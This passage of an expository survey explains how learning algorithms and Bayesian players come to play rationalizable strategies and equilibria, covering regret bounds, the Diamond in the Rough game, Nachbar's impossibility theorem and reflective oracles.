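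To find what follows from common strong belief without any such restrictions, we have to include all possible beliefs. In a type structure that contains them all, the result is the set of strategies that survive an elimination procedure called extensive-form rationalizability. At each round, a strategy survives only if it is optimal for a player who, for each earlier round, strongly believes that the others play strategies that survived that round. *Epistemic game theory without types structures* (Battigalli, Corrao and Sanna, 2020) replaces types with the set of all belief hierarchies, including incoherent ones. It characterises rationality and common strong belief in rationality by a version of the same procedure, which also covers games where payoffs depend on players' beliefs.

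## Whether learning from past payoffs removes dominated strategies

Unlike the players discussed so far, many learning algorithms have no view of what the others are thinking. They track what each strategy has earned, or would have earned, and shift towards the ones that have done best. When such learners play the same game against each other many times, they usually stop playing the strategies that iterated strict dominance removes. But some standard performance guarantees don't ensure this, and in some games eliminating these strategies takes so long that the result has little practical meaning.

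### Adaptive learning

In *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, Milgrom and Roberts (1991) studied a very broad class of learners. Roughly, a player learns adaptively if strategies that the other players abandoned long ago eventually stop influencing the player's choices. More exactly, for any date t′ there is a later date after which the player chooses only strategies that are undominated against the combinations of strategies the others have used since t′.

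This definition leaves open how the player forecasts the others' choices. It covers a player who always best responds to the previous round. It also covers fictitious play, in which a player best responds to the frequencies of the others' past choices, because the frequency of an abandoned strategy shrinks towards zero.

Adaptive learners end up playing only strategies that survive iterated strict dominance. In the three-by-three game, a mixture of T and B dominates M whatever Column plays, so Row stops playing M after some date t′. Column must then eventually choose only strategies that are undominated against T and B, which leaves only L. Once Row has seen only L for long enough, Row chooses only T. The same induction works in any finite game. If all play after some date survives n rounds of elimination, then all play after some later date survives n + 1.

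*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) seems to disagree, arguing that an agent who observes only its own rewards can discover the first round of elimination from its data, but cannot discover the second without reasoning about the other agent's incentives. This is true while Row is still playing M, since C and R may then have earned Column high payoffs. But once Row has given up M, Column's own payoffs favour L, whether or not Column knows why Row changed.

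Adaptive learning does not select among the strategies that survive elimination. In matching pennies every strategy survives, so the theorem allows any pattern of play. The theorem is more informative when the surviving strategies lie close together. In *Rationalizability and learning in games with strategic heterogeneity*, Barthel and Hoffmann (2017) study games in which some players want to raise their choices when others do and some want to lower them. They show that all rationalizable strategies lie between a highest and a lowest surviving strategy, so adaptive play must end up between those two.

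### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

Computer scientists usually judge a learner by its regret. Halpern and Pass's players minimise regret in advance of a single choice, but here regret is a score for a whole history of play. Suppose that in round t the learner plays aₜ and the others play bₜ. After T rounds, the learner's average regrets are:

external regret = max over a of (1/T) Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

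swap regret = max over φ of (1/T) Σₜ [u(φ(aₜ), bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

External regret compares the learner's payoffs with what it would have earned by playing a single strategy a in every round. Swap regret compares them with what it would have earned by applying a replacement rule φ to its choices, such as playing T whenever it played M and keeping every other choice the same. Regret vanishes if the average per round falls to zero or below as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other players do.

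Each kind of regret corresponds to a kind of equilibrium. Suppose a mediator privately recommends a strategy to each player, as in Brandenburger and Dekel's a posteriori equilibria, except that everyone knows the distribution from which the mediator draws the profile. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* if following each recommendation is a best response when the others follow theirs. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no player would do better by committing to a single strategy before hearing the recommendation. If every learner's swap regret vanishes, the frequencies of the profiles they play approach the set of correlated equilibria. If only their external regret vanishes, the frequencies approach the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria.

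Every strategy that has positive probability in a correlated equilibrium is rationalizable. A player who receives the recommendation s can work out the probability of each combination of recommendations to the others, and s is a best response to that belief. The belief gives probability 1 to strategies that the others play in the equilibrium, so the equilibrium's strategies form a self-justifying collection and elimination never removes any of them.

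Learners with vanishing swap regret therefore play eliminated strategies in a share of rounds that goes to zero. Otherwise, some subsequence of the frequencies of play would converge to a correlated equilibrium that gives an eliminated strategy positive probability, and no such equilibrium exists.

In the three-by-three game we can calculate how small these shares must be. Suppose each player's average swap regret is at most ε.

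- In the rounds where Row played M, at least one of T and B would have earned 0.5 more on average. Row therefore plays M in at most a share 2ε of all rounds.
- Replacing C and R by L gains Column at least 1 whenever Row is not playing M, and loses at most 3 when Row is. Column therefore plays C or R in at most a share 9ε of rounds.
- Replacing B by T gains Row 3 whenever Column plays L and loses at most 3 otherwise. Row therefore plays B in less than a share 19ε of rounds.

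All three bounds shrink to zero with ε, but each is weaker than the one before because it includes the errors from earlier rounds. The accumulated errors become a serious problem in games with many rounds of elimination.

### What vanishing external regret allows

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showed in 2013 that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2022) starts from this result. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives a particularly simple example, which we can describe as two drivers choosing between two roads. A driver's cost is 1 on an empty road and 2 on a shared one. On either road, a driver can also pay a toll of 0.25 that brings no benefit.

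| Your choice | Your cost if the other driver takes road 1 | Your cost if the other driver takes road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Road 1** | 2 | 1 |
| **Road 1 with toll** | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| **Road 2** | 1 | 2 |
| **Road 2 with toll** | 1.25 | 2.25 |

Paying the toll is strictly dominated. Suppose both drivers always pay it and take different roads, swapping every day. Each has a cost of 1.25 a day. A driver who had always taken the same road without paying the toll would have shared it every other day, at an average cost of 1.5. Always taking the same road and paying the toll would have cost even more. So neither driver has any external regret, and the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

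External regret does not capture the wasted toll because it compares a driver's payoffs with those from one fixed choice, so dropping the toll also means no longer alternating. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each choice, so a driver can drop the toll and keep alternating. Replacing each toll road with the same road without the toll saves 0.25 every day, so each driver's average swap regret is at least 0.25.

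Piliouras and colleagues also construct algorithms that play this way. Each agent stores a script of its own moves and the costs it expects to see each day. It follows the script until the costs differ from those it expects, then switches permanently to a standard algorithm with vanishing external regret. The algorithm's total regret therefore grows no faster than √T against any opponent, including one who departs from the script.

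When two of these agents meet, the costs always match, so they pay the toll forever. The record of play matches the coarse correlated equilibrium exactly after an even number of days and is off by one day after an odd number. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/T, which is usually considered an excellent rate. The algorithms are also *strongly uncoupled*, meaning each agent uses only its own past payoffs and a little memory, without knowing the other agent's payoffs.

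Piliouras and colleagues describe these algorithms as "adversarially selected". Somebody has to write two matching scripts and install them before play begins. The theorem proves that fast convergence and vanishing external regret are not enough to rule out dominated strategies, but it gives no reason to expect that an algorithm anyone would normally use will play them.

Low *proximal regret* is a requirement between low external regret and low swap regret, and standard gradient methods satisfy it. Piliouras and colleagues show that it doesn't rule out dominated strategies either. In their example, both players choose A with probability 0.4, C with probability 0.4 and an inferior copy of A with probability 0.2, and they always make the same choice. The copy's payoff is 0.2 lower than A's against everything. A player would therefore gain by replacing the copy with A, but the corresponding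 equilibrium concept doesn't require that replacement by itself to be unprofitable. The requirement covers, for instance, replacing the copy with an even mixture of A and C, which lowers the player's payoff because C does badly when the opponent plays the copy.

### What ordinary algorithms do

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is one of the most common algorithms with vanishing external regret. It chooses each strategy with probability proportional to exp(ηS), where S is the total payoff the strategy would have earned so far and η is a learning rate. In the road game, each road with a toll falls 0.25 further behind the same road without it every day, so after t days it is exp(−0.25ηt) times as likely to be chosen as the toll-free version. With η = 0.1, this ratio is less than 1% after 200 days.

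The same reasoning works when only a mixture dominates a strategy. In each round of the three-by-three game, the average of T's and B's total payoffs rises by at least 0.5 more than M's total. After t rounds, at least one of T and B is therefore ahead of M by at least 0.5t, so the probability of playing M falls exponentially.

Random errors in the payoffs don't necessarily prevent elimination. *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* (2009) adds noise to the replicator dynamic, a continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, and proves by induction on the rounds of elimination that only iteratively undominated strategies survive. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) uses the same induction for a wider family of reinforcement-learning rules. *Learning in games with continuous action sets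 and unknown payoff functions* (2016) also studies the elimination of dominated strategies, for discrete-time learners who estimate their payoffs and use shrinking step sizes.

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) identify a property that many ordinary algorithms share. They call a strategy δ-empirically dominated if one other strategy has earned strictly more in all but a fraction δ of the rounds so far. A learner is *domination-avoiding* if it almost never plays such strategies once δ is small enough and enough rounds have passed. This requirement is weak because it applies only to strategies that have nearly always done worse than the same alternative.

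Nisan and Zerah prove that when all the players are domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they play iteratively dominated strategies goes to zero. Domination-avoiding algorithms include fictitious play, multiplicative weights with fixed or falling learning rates, and every algorithm with vanishing swap regret. They also include learners that keep a separate record for each of finitely many situations, such as each combination of the previous round's choices. The theorem covers only dominance by pure strategies, so it doesn't apply to M in the three-by-three game. If Column alternates between L and C, neither T nor B beats M consistently, and a domination-avoiding learner may keep playing M.

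Algorithms that guarantee only vanishing external regret can fall outside the class. Nisan and Zerah show this in a pricing game between two sellers with no production costs, where most buyers, but not all, choose the cheaper seller. If the sellers charge p and q, the first gets a share 1/(1 + exp(p − q)) of the market. The equilibrium price is 2, and elimination on a fine grid of prices leaves only prices very close to 2.

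But suppose both sellers charge 3 in 100 of every 103 rounds and charge 100 in the other three. They split the market each time, so each earns about 2.91 per round. The best fixed price, about 95, would earn only about 2.75, because it undercuts the other seller in the three high-priced rounds but sells almost nothing in the rest. Neither seller therefore has external regret, even though elimination removes both prices they charge. They do have swap regret, because either seller would earn more by charging 2.6 in the rounds where it charges 3.

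Ordinary algorithms did not find such patterns in Nisan and Zerah's simulations. Multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, both standard algorithms, chose among 15 prices for a million rounds and settled at the competitive level. By contrast, in simulations that Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020, Q-learning sellers typically captured about 70% of the difference in profit between competition and monopoly.

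As Nisan and Zerah explain, a Q-learner values an action by its immediate payoff plus the payoffs it expects afterwards, so it can learn that cutting its price today leads to a price war tomorrow. A high price is dominated in the one-round game but may be a good choice in the repeated game. Elimination fails here because the Q-learner optimizes for the repeated game, not because it learns badly.

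### Chaos among the survivors

Even if learners' average swap regret vanishes, their strategies may never converge. Piliouras and colleagues prove this for a family of games with six agents, each of whom has two strategies and plays two-player games with the others. When the agents follow the replicator dynamic, their average swap regret falls in inverse proportion to elapsed time, and the time average of each agent's strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium. But their actual strategies move chaotically, so tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different paths.

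The result is possible because each agent has only two strategies. The replicator dynamic always has low external regret, but its swap regret can remain high in larger games. With two strategies, the only replacement rule that external regret doesn't cover is exchanging them, and the gain from doing so equals the gain from always playing one plus the gain from always playing the other.

The chaos doesn't conflict with elimination, because elimination removes nothing in these games. Every agent plays both of its strategies with positive probability in the Nash equilibrium. If elimination leaves a single profile, learners with vanishing swap regret play it in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

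The proof also requires that each of the six agents, which form two groups of three, start with exactly the same strategy as its counterpart in the other group. A randomly chosen starting point has probability zero of meeting this condition. When Piliouras and colleagues added slight asymmetries in simulations, the agents left the chaotic pattern and moved into regular cycles. Which cycle they reached depended on the exact asymmetry.

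### Why later rounds can take exponentially long

The theorems about elimination in the limit don't say how long learners need. Wu, Xu and Yao (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, show that the time can grow exponentially with the number of strategies. They call their example Diamond in the Rough. Here is a version with three strategies per player and a penalty of 20:

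| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 1, 1 | 1, −20 | 1, −20 |
| **A plays 2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −20 |
| **A plays 3** | −20, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

Strategy 2 dominates strategy 1 for A. Once A's strategy 1 is eliminated, strategy 2 dominates strategy 1 for B. Strategy 3 then dominates strategy 2 for A, and after that for B. Both players get their highest possible payoff at (3, 3), which is also the only correlated equilibrium. If each player has K strategies, elimination takes 2K − 2 rounds to reach (K, K).

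Suppose both players favour whichever strategy would have earned the most in total, and A takes 100 rounds to give up strategy 1. In each of those rounds, B would have earned 21 less from strategy 2 than from strategy 1. Once A switches to strategy 2, B's strategy 2 earns only 1 more per round than B's strategy 1, so it needs another 2,100 rounds to catch up. By then B has played strategy 1 for 2,200 rounds, and in each of them A would have earned 22 less from strategy 3 than from strategy 2. A's strategy 3 therefore needs another 48,400 rounds to catch up, even though B is now playing strategy 2. Each step of elimination takes many times longer than the last, because the better strategy has to make up for a longer history in which it would have earned much less.

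Wu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for *dual averaging*, a family of learning algorithms that includes multiplicative weights and fictitious play, when the learning rate never increases. If the penalty is at least 3K², there is at least a one-in-four chance that one of the two learners gives essentially no probability to its equilibrium strategy in the first 3ᴷ⁻² rounds. With 20 strategies, that is about 387 million rounds. The result holds even if the learners see exactly what every strategy would have earned.

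Low swap regret doesn't solve the problem either. Errors accumulate as they did in the three-by-three game, and in Diamond in the Rough with a penalty of c they can grow by a factor of about c in each round of elimination. Players can therefore have an average swap regret of ε and never play K, unless ε is smaller than about 1/c²ᴷ⁻². For K = c = 10, Wu and colleagues calculate that one of the best algorithms available guarantees an ε of one billionth after 10¹³ rounds of play. That ε is far too large to ensure that the players ever reach (10, 10).

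### Learning faster by forgetting

If past payoffs cause the delay, learners should give them less weight. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3-DH, does this under *bandit feedback*, where each learner sees only a noisy payoff for the strategy it played. It modifies Exp3, a version of multiplicative weights for bandit feedback.

In each round, Exp3-DH chooses a strategy at random, mostly according to exponential weights but with a small probability of trying any strategy. It divides the observed payoff by the probability with which it chose that strategy, to compensate for the rounds when it plays another strategy and doesn't observe this one's payoff. Before adding the result to the strategy's score, it multiplies every old score by (t/(t + 1))^β. After t rounds, a payoff from round τ therefore has weight (τ/t)^β.

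With β = 9, the first half of the history has only about 0.1% of the total weight, compared with half if β were 0. Recent experience therefore soon outweighs older experience when the other players change their behaviour, but the weights still fall gradually enough for the algorithm to average out the noise.

Suppose the smallest payoff advantage that matters during elimination is Δ. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, each round of elimination multiplies the time needed so far by roughly (1 + 8/Δ)^(1/(1+β)), as long as this exceeds a fixed minimum delay. Over L rounds, the factors multiply to about (1 + 8/Δ)^(L/(1+β)). This is exponential in L if β is zero, but less than 1 + 8/Δ if β is at least L. With N players and K strategies each, the total time is at most of the order of

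max(N³, K^1.5) · β^1.5 / min(ε, Δ)³

up to logarithmic factors, where ε limits the probability that remains on eliminated strategies. This result concerns the learners' current strategies, so it doesn't rely on averaging over the whole history.

In experiments on Diamond in the Rough with 20 strategies, the standard algorithms completed only 5 or 6 of the 38 rounds of elimination in 100 million rounds of play, while Exp3-DH got much further. Wu and colleagues also tested Exp3-DH on George Akerlof's market for used cars. Buyers in this market can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay more than the average car is worth. The owners of the best cars therefore withdraw, which lowers the average and drives out the next best. In simulated markets with 50 and 200 sellers, learners using Exp3-DH reached this collapse sooner than those using the standard algorithms.

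The guarantee holds only if all players use Exp3-DH. Wang and colleagues point out that Exp3-DH also has no known regret guarantee, so its result need not be an equilibrium when several profiles survive elimination.

### Finding equilibria that are also rationalizable

Wang and colleagues begin with an even simpler method for finding one rationalizable profile. The players start with any profile. Each player then tries every strategy against the others' current choices, enough times to average out the noise, and switches to the best one. The players do this step L times, where L is the number of rounds that elimination takes.

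The method works because a best response to strategies that survive n rounds of elimination survives n + 1 rounds. In the three-by-three game, suppose the players start at (M, R). T and B are equally good against R, so Row may move to B, while Column stays at R because R is best against M. At (B, R), Row can stay at B and Column moves to L. At (B, L), Row moves to T and Column stays at L. The players reach (T, L) in three steps, and three rounds of elimination also leave only (T, L).

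With N players and A strategies each, this method takes about LNA/Δ² plays of the game, ignoring logarithmic factors. Δ is a tolerance, and the method may keep strategies that are dominated by less than Δ. The number of plays is much lower than for Exp3-DH, whose bound grows with N³ and 1/Δ³. The method also puts no probability on strategies that elimination removes by a margin of more than Δ.

To find a coarse correlated equilibrium, Wang and colleagues start Hedge at the rationalizable profile. As long as everyone else plays rationalizable strategies, any eliminated strategy does worse than some alternative, so it never builds up the misleadingly good record that slows learners down in Diamond in the Rough. Large learning rates and repeated trials at the beginning keep noise from pushing players away from rationalizable strategies. At the end, the algorithm removes all strategies that have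 very small probabilities.

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε through a permitted deviation. The complexities of the tasks are as follows, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Task | Plays of the game needed |
|---|---|
| Find one rationalizable profile | LNA/Δ² |
| Find a rationalizable coarse correlated ε-equilibrium | LNA/Δ² + NA/ε² |
| Find a rationalizable correlated ε-equilibrium | LNA/Δ² + NA²/min(ε², Δ²) |

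Reaching correlated equilibrium requires a more complicated version of Hedge, which runs a separate copy for each strategy the player might want to replace. A copy learns little while the player rarely uses its strategy, so the algorithm adjusts each copy's learning rate to how much feedback that copy has received.

Wang and colleagues also show how to use any existing method for finding equilibria. The players first find an equilibrium of a small game consisting of one rationalizable profile. If a player has a better response outside the small game, that response is rationalizable, so the players add it to the game and try again. They need at most NA attempts.

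These procedures require more coordination than independent learning. Players take turns experimenting while the others keep their strategies fixed, so they must agree on a schedule beforehand, although they needn't communicate once play begins. Nisan and Zerah's later theorem covers many more algorithms and requires no schedule, but it applies only in the limit and doesn't establish how many rounds the learners need.

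Wang and colleagues conjecture that the factor L is necessary for finding a rationalizable profile, but this is not known. They prove that any method needs at least about NA/Δ² plays, even when elimination takes no more than two rounds. Deciding whether one particular strategy is rationalizable can take far more plays, about Aᴺ⁻¹/Δ², because a single combination of the others' choices may determine whether the strategy is dominated. With ten players and ten strategies each, there are a billion such combinations. Learners can therefore find rationalizable strategies to play long before they could identify all of them.

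## Whether agents that learn to predict each other reach equilibrium

A learner can try to predict the other players and choose a best response to its predictions, instead of only tracking payoffs. Predicting them is harder than predicting a fixed process, because they may be predicting the learner in the same way.

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who learn to predict each other in an infinitely repeated game. Each player observes all past actions and maximises the sum of their own payoffs, with later payoffs discounted. In this game, a strategy specifies the probability of each action after every possible history. Each player starts with a prior (a probability distribution over the others' strategies), updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response to it. Players know their own payoffs, but they needn't know the others' payoffs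 or believe that the others are rational.

A player's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players use. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other, and their play approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

### How predictions become accurate

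Suppose a player's prior gives probability w to the opponent's actual strategy. Let Q(h) be the true probability of a history h, and P(h) the probability that the player gave it at the start. The actual strategy contributes wQ(h) to P(h), so P(h) ≥ wQ(h), and therefore

log(Q(h)/P(h)) ≤ log(1/w).

The left side measures how much better the true strategy predicted the history than the player did. In each round, it grows on average by the relative entropy between the true probabilities of the opponent's next action and the player's forecast. Relative entropy is zero if the forecast is right and positive otherwise. Since the left side can't exceed log(1/w), these relative entropies add up to at most log(1/w) on average, even over an infinite game.

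If the opponent has two actions, a forecast that is wrong by d uses up at least 2d² of this budget. A player who initially gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand has a budget of about 6.9, and an error of 0.1 uses up at least 0.02 of it. The player will therefore make errors of 0.1 or more in at most about 345 rounds on average. An initial probability of one in a million only doubles this limit.

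David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a stronger result in 1962, that the player's forecast of the entire future, not just of the next round, converges to the true probabilities. This requires only that the player give positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. That condition is called absolute continuity, and it follows from a grain of truth. An accurate forecast can still be uncertain, since the best possible forecast against an opponent who tosses a fair coin is 50%.

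Once the players' forecasts are accurate, each is choosing a best response to nearly correct beliefs about what will happen. But in a Nash equilibrium, they must also be right that other moves would not do better, and they may never learn how an opponent would respond to moves they don't make. Kalai and Lehrer therefore construct modified strategies, in which each player does what the opponent expects after any history that play doesn't reach. These strategies produce almost the same play as the real ones, and each is nearly a best response to the other. The players' moves therefore look like those of an approximate equilibrium, even if their real strategies don't form one.

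### Priors with and without a grain of truth

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two players repeat this game, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Each thinks the other either always defects or uses a *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until someone defects and defecting forever after. Let p be the probability each assigns to the grim trigger.

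A player who starts by cooperating gets a total of 30 against a grim trigger and 9 against a constant defector. One who starts by defecting gets 14 and 10. Cooperating first is therefore better if p is more than 1/17, and the best response is then a grim trigger. If p is less, the best response is to always defect. Either way, the opponent considered the player's strategy possible, so both priors contain a grain of truth.

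If both players start with p = 1/2, they cooperate forever. If one starts with 1/2 and the other with 1/20, the first cooperates and the second defects in the first round, and both defect from then on. The second player realises after that round that the opponent would have kept cooperating, but the opponent's grim trigger strategy is to defect forever after a single defection. In both cases, the players predict each other perfectly from the second round and play an equilibrium.

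Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this example loses its grain of truth if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player thinks the opponent is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or constant defection. The best response is to defect once to find out which it is, then cooperate forever if the opponent cooperated in the first round. This strategy is not tit-for-tat, constant defection or a grim trigger. When two such players meet, both defect in the first round, and each takes the other for a constant defector. They then predict each other's moves correctly, because they are wrong only about what would have happened if one of them had cooperated.

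In matching pennies, players whose beliefs lack a grain of truth can fail even to predict each other. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, considers players who each think that the other always plays heads, always plays tails or tosses a fair coin. Suppose the player who wants to match starts with heads and the opponent starts with tails. The matcher then thinks the opponent probably always plays tails, and switches to tails. The opponent, having seen heads, expects more heads and stays with tails. After losing the second round, the opponent has seen both heads and tails and concludes that the matcher is tossing a coin. Any choice then seems equally good, so the opponent may as well keep playing tails. If so, the opponent loses every later round while forecasting a 50% chance of winning.

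The opponent's prior gave no probability to a strategy that reacts to the first move, although reacting was optimal for both players. Having both players toss coins doesn't fix this, because tossing a coin forever is not optimal for a player who gives these constant strategies any probability.

### Nachbar's evil twins

Perhaps the players simply need to consider more strategies. Nachbar proved that this doesn't help in many games. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), which appeared in a journal in 2005, he considers the set of strategies that each player thinks the other might use, and shows that the sets can't have all of these properties:

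- **Learnability.** Players learn to predict any strategies in these sets, at least in almost all rounds.
- **Consistency.** Each player has a nearly optimal strategy in the set that the other considers possible.
- **Diversity.** The sets include simple variations on their members. If one player's set contains a pure strategy, the other's contains a strategy that responds to its moves according to any fixed rule. For every strategy that randomises, there is also a pure strategy whose moves it always makes with at least some minimum probability.

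In matching pennies, every pure strategy s has what Nachbar calls an *evil twin*, the opponent's strategy that always makes the move that beats s. A player who used s and learned to predict the evil twin would expect to lose every round and would switch. So if s is optimal, the player must be unable to learn to predict its evil twin. But the evil twin is no more complicated than s. If s is a computer program, its evil twin can be the same program with heads and tails exchanged where necessary. Diversity therefore requires the player to consider the evil twin possible, and learnability requires the player to be able to predict it.

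Randomising doesn't avoid this problem. If a randomising strategy is optimal, so is any pure strategy that always picks a move the randomising strategy would make with positive probability, and that pure strategy has an evil twin. Nachbar's 2003 paper extends the argument to players who randomise and are only approximately optimal, if the approximation is close enough.

The theorem applies to sufficiently impatient players if neither has a weakly dominant action. It applies at any level of patience if the most each player can guarantee with a fixed action is less than what they would get by best responding to an opponent who is minimizing their payoff. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, these amounts are 0 and 1/2. The theorem does not apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma because defecting is dominant in each round, so an impatient player can always defect without predicting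 anything.

Diversity is a mild requirement, met by the set of strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds and by the set that a computer program can carry out. Adding more complex strategies to the set also makes the players' best responses more complex. According to the abstract of Nachbar's 1997 paper, optimising players whose beliefs meet a similar condition will often each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Players can avoid this only if their initial beliefs already contain some element of an equilibrium.

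### Private payoffs

Nachbar's theorem restricts what players consider possible. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) allows any beliefs and any learning rule based on observed actions, but assumes that players optimise exactly and don't know each other's precise payoffs.

In their example, A and B play matching pennies for snacks. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the pennies differ, A buys B a drink or a bag of chips. Each player's tastes are private and, from the other's point of view, drawn from a continuous probability distribution.

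Suppose B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127. B will randomize only if heads and tails have *exactly* equal expected utility at this probability. There are only countably many histories, and hence countably many forecasts that B could ever make, so the probability that B's tastes produce this equality at any of them is zero. If the players care only about the current round, B therefore always strictly prefers heads or tails, and so does A. But if each could predict the other's choice, one of them would want to change their own, so at least one must be predicting badly.

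James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future, and Foster and Young extend it to players with any degree of patience. Players who predict well would have to randomise for many rounds in a row, because otherwise an opponent could exploit them, but for almost all payoffs they are unwilling to do this. The theorem covers all finite two-player zero-sum games whose equilibria give every action positive probability, if we add small enough random amounts to the payoffs. For almost all of the resulting payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

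The players' average behavior might still look like equilibrium to an outside observer. Under fictitious play, for instance, the frequencies of heads and tails in ordinary matching pennies approach one half. But the players fail to predict their particular opponent's next move.

### Replies to the impossibility results

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar requires players to learn too much. In the coordination game with options 1 and 2, the evil twin of "always choose 1" is "always choose 2", which earns both players nothing. Two players who optimise and predict each other would never keep playing this way, so they don't need to be able to learn it. Norman shows that if only optimal play has to be learnable, diverse beliefs can be consistent in many coordination games. But in matching pennies the evil twin is also optimising, and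 the inconsistency remains for impatient players.

Players can also learn without Bayesian updating. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players hold a hypothesis about their opponents' strategies, test it often against recent moves and adopt a new one when it fails. They choose nearly best responses to their current hypothesis. Unlike Bayesians, they can come to believe something their original beliefs ruled out.

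Neither reply gives Bayesian players a large set of strategies that contains their own best responses in every game. Finding such a set became known as the grain of truth problem.

### Reflective oracles

An agent can predict an opponent by running a copy of its program. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation has to run another simulation inside it, and neither calculation ever finishes. Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015 to avoid this regress.

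An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult during a calculation. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T may itself consult the same oracle. The rules are as follows:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
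- Otherwise, it may give either answer or choose randomly between them.

The last case arises when the probability is exactly p, and it can also arise when T sometimes runs forever without an output.

Self-reference seems to make such an oracle impossible. Leike and colleagues consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, whether yes or no, that answer would be wrong.

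Now suppose the oracle answers yes with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were more than 1/2, the rules would require q = 1, and if it were less, they would require q = 0. We have just seen that neither works, so every reflective oracle must answer yes to this question with probability exactly 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2 too, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to randomise.

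This is also how an agent with an oracle chooses between two actions. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let V(a) and V(b) be the expected values of the actions. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½[1 + V(a) − V(b)]

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If a is better, the answer is yes, and the agent chooses a. If b is better, the answer is no, and the agent chooses b. If they are equally good, the oracle's answer may be random. The oracle can then randomise in just the proportions that keep the other players' answers consistent, as players do in a mixed equilibrium.

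Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, although we can never tell how close the current guess is. The program builds partial oracles that answer the first k questions to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ, checks each for contradictions by running the relevant programs for k steps, and extends those that pass.

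### What agents with a shared oracle can learn

Leike and colleagues consider the set of all strategies that a program with access to one reflective oracle can carry out. The set includes every computable strategy, and it also includes best responses to beliefs about the whole set, because an agent can use the oracle to work out its forecasts and choose its action.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. They construct a belief ζ that belongs to the set. For each strategy in the set, ζ gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy gives it, which is the inequality P(h) ≥ wQ(h) again. If all players hold this belief about each opponent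 and choose best responses with the help of the oracle, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies, so in any computable repeated game that the players know, their play approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

This doesn't contradict Nachbar, because the set is not diverse in his sense. It contains a randomising strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the t-th program's action and takes the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the set corresponds to some program in the list, so each makes at least one move that this strategy never makes. The set therefore lacks the pure variation that Nachbar requires. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because the players consider only countably many games and strategies, and we can't add arbitrary real numbers to their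 payoffs. The oracle also affects the players' beliefs, because it determines how programs that never finish are treated. This leaves enough freedom to make heads and tails exactly equally good.

Both papers also cover players who don't know the game. For these players, a best response to their beliefs may not be good enough. An agent who believes that an untried action would cause a permanent loss will avoid it, and may never discover that the action was harmless and valuable. Kalai and Lehrer's repair for wrong beliefs about opponents' reactions doesn't work here, because the payoff from the untried action may be set by the game rather than by opponents' reactions.

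Leike and colleagues therefore use *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. An agent that gives the untried action some chance of being valuable will sometimes try it long enough to find out. If all agents use Thompson sampling over the environments computable with the oracle, then for every ε > 0 the probability that each agent's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This holds for any computable game, not just repeated ones. Wyeth and colleagues note that the agents don't need to know at first that there are other players. Limit-computable strategies are enough for this result, provided that the agents' prior probabilities are themselves computable to any desired precision and sum to 1.

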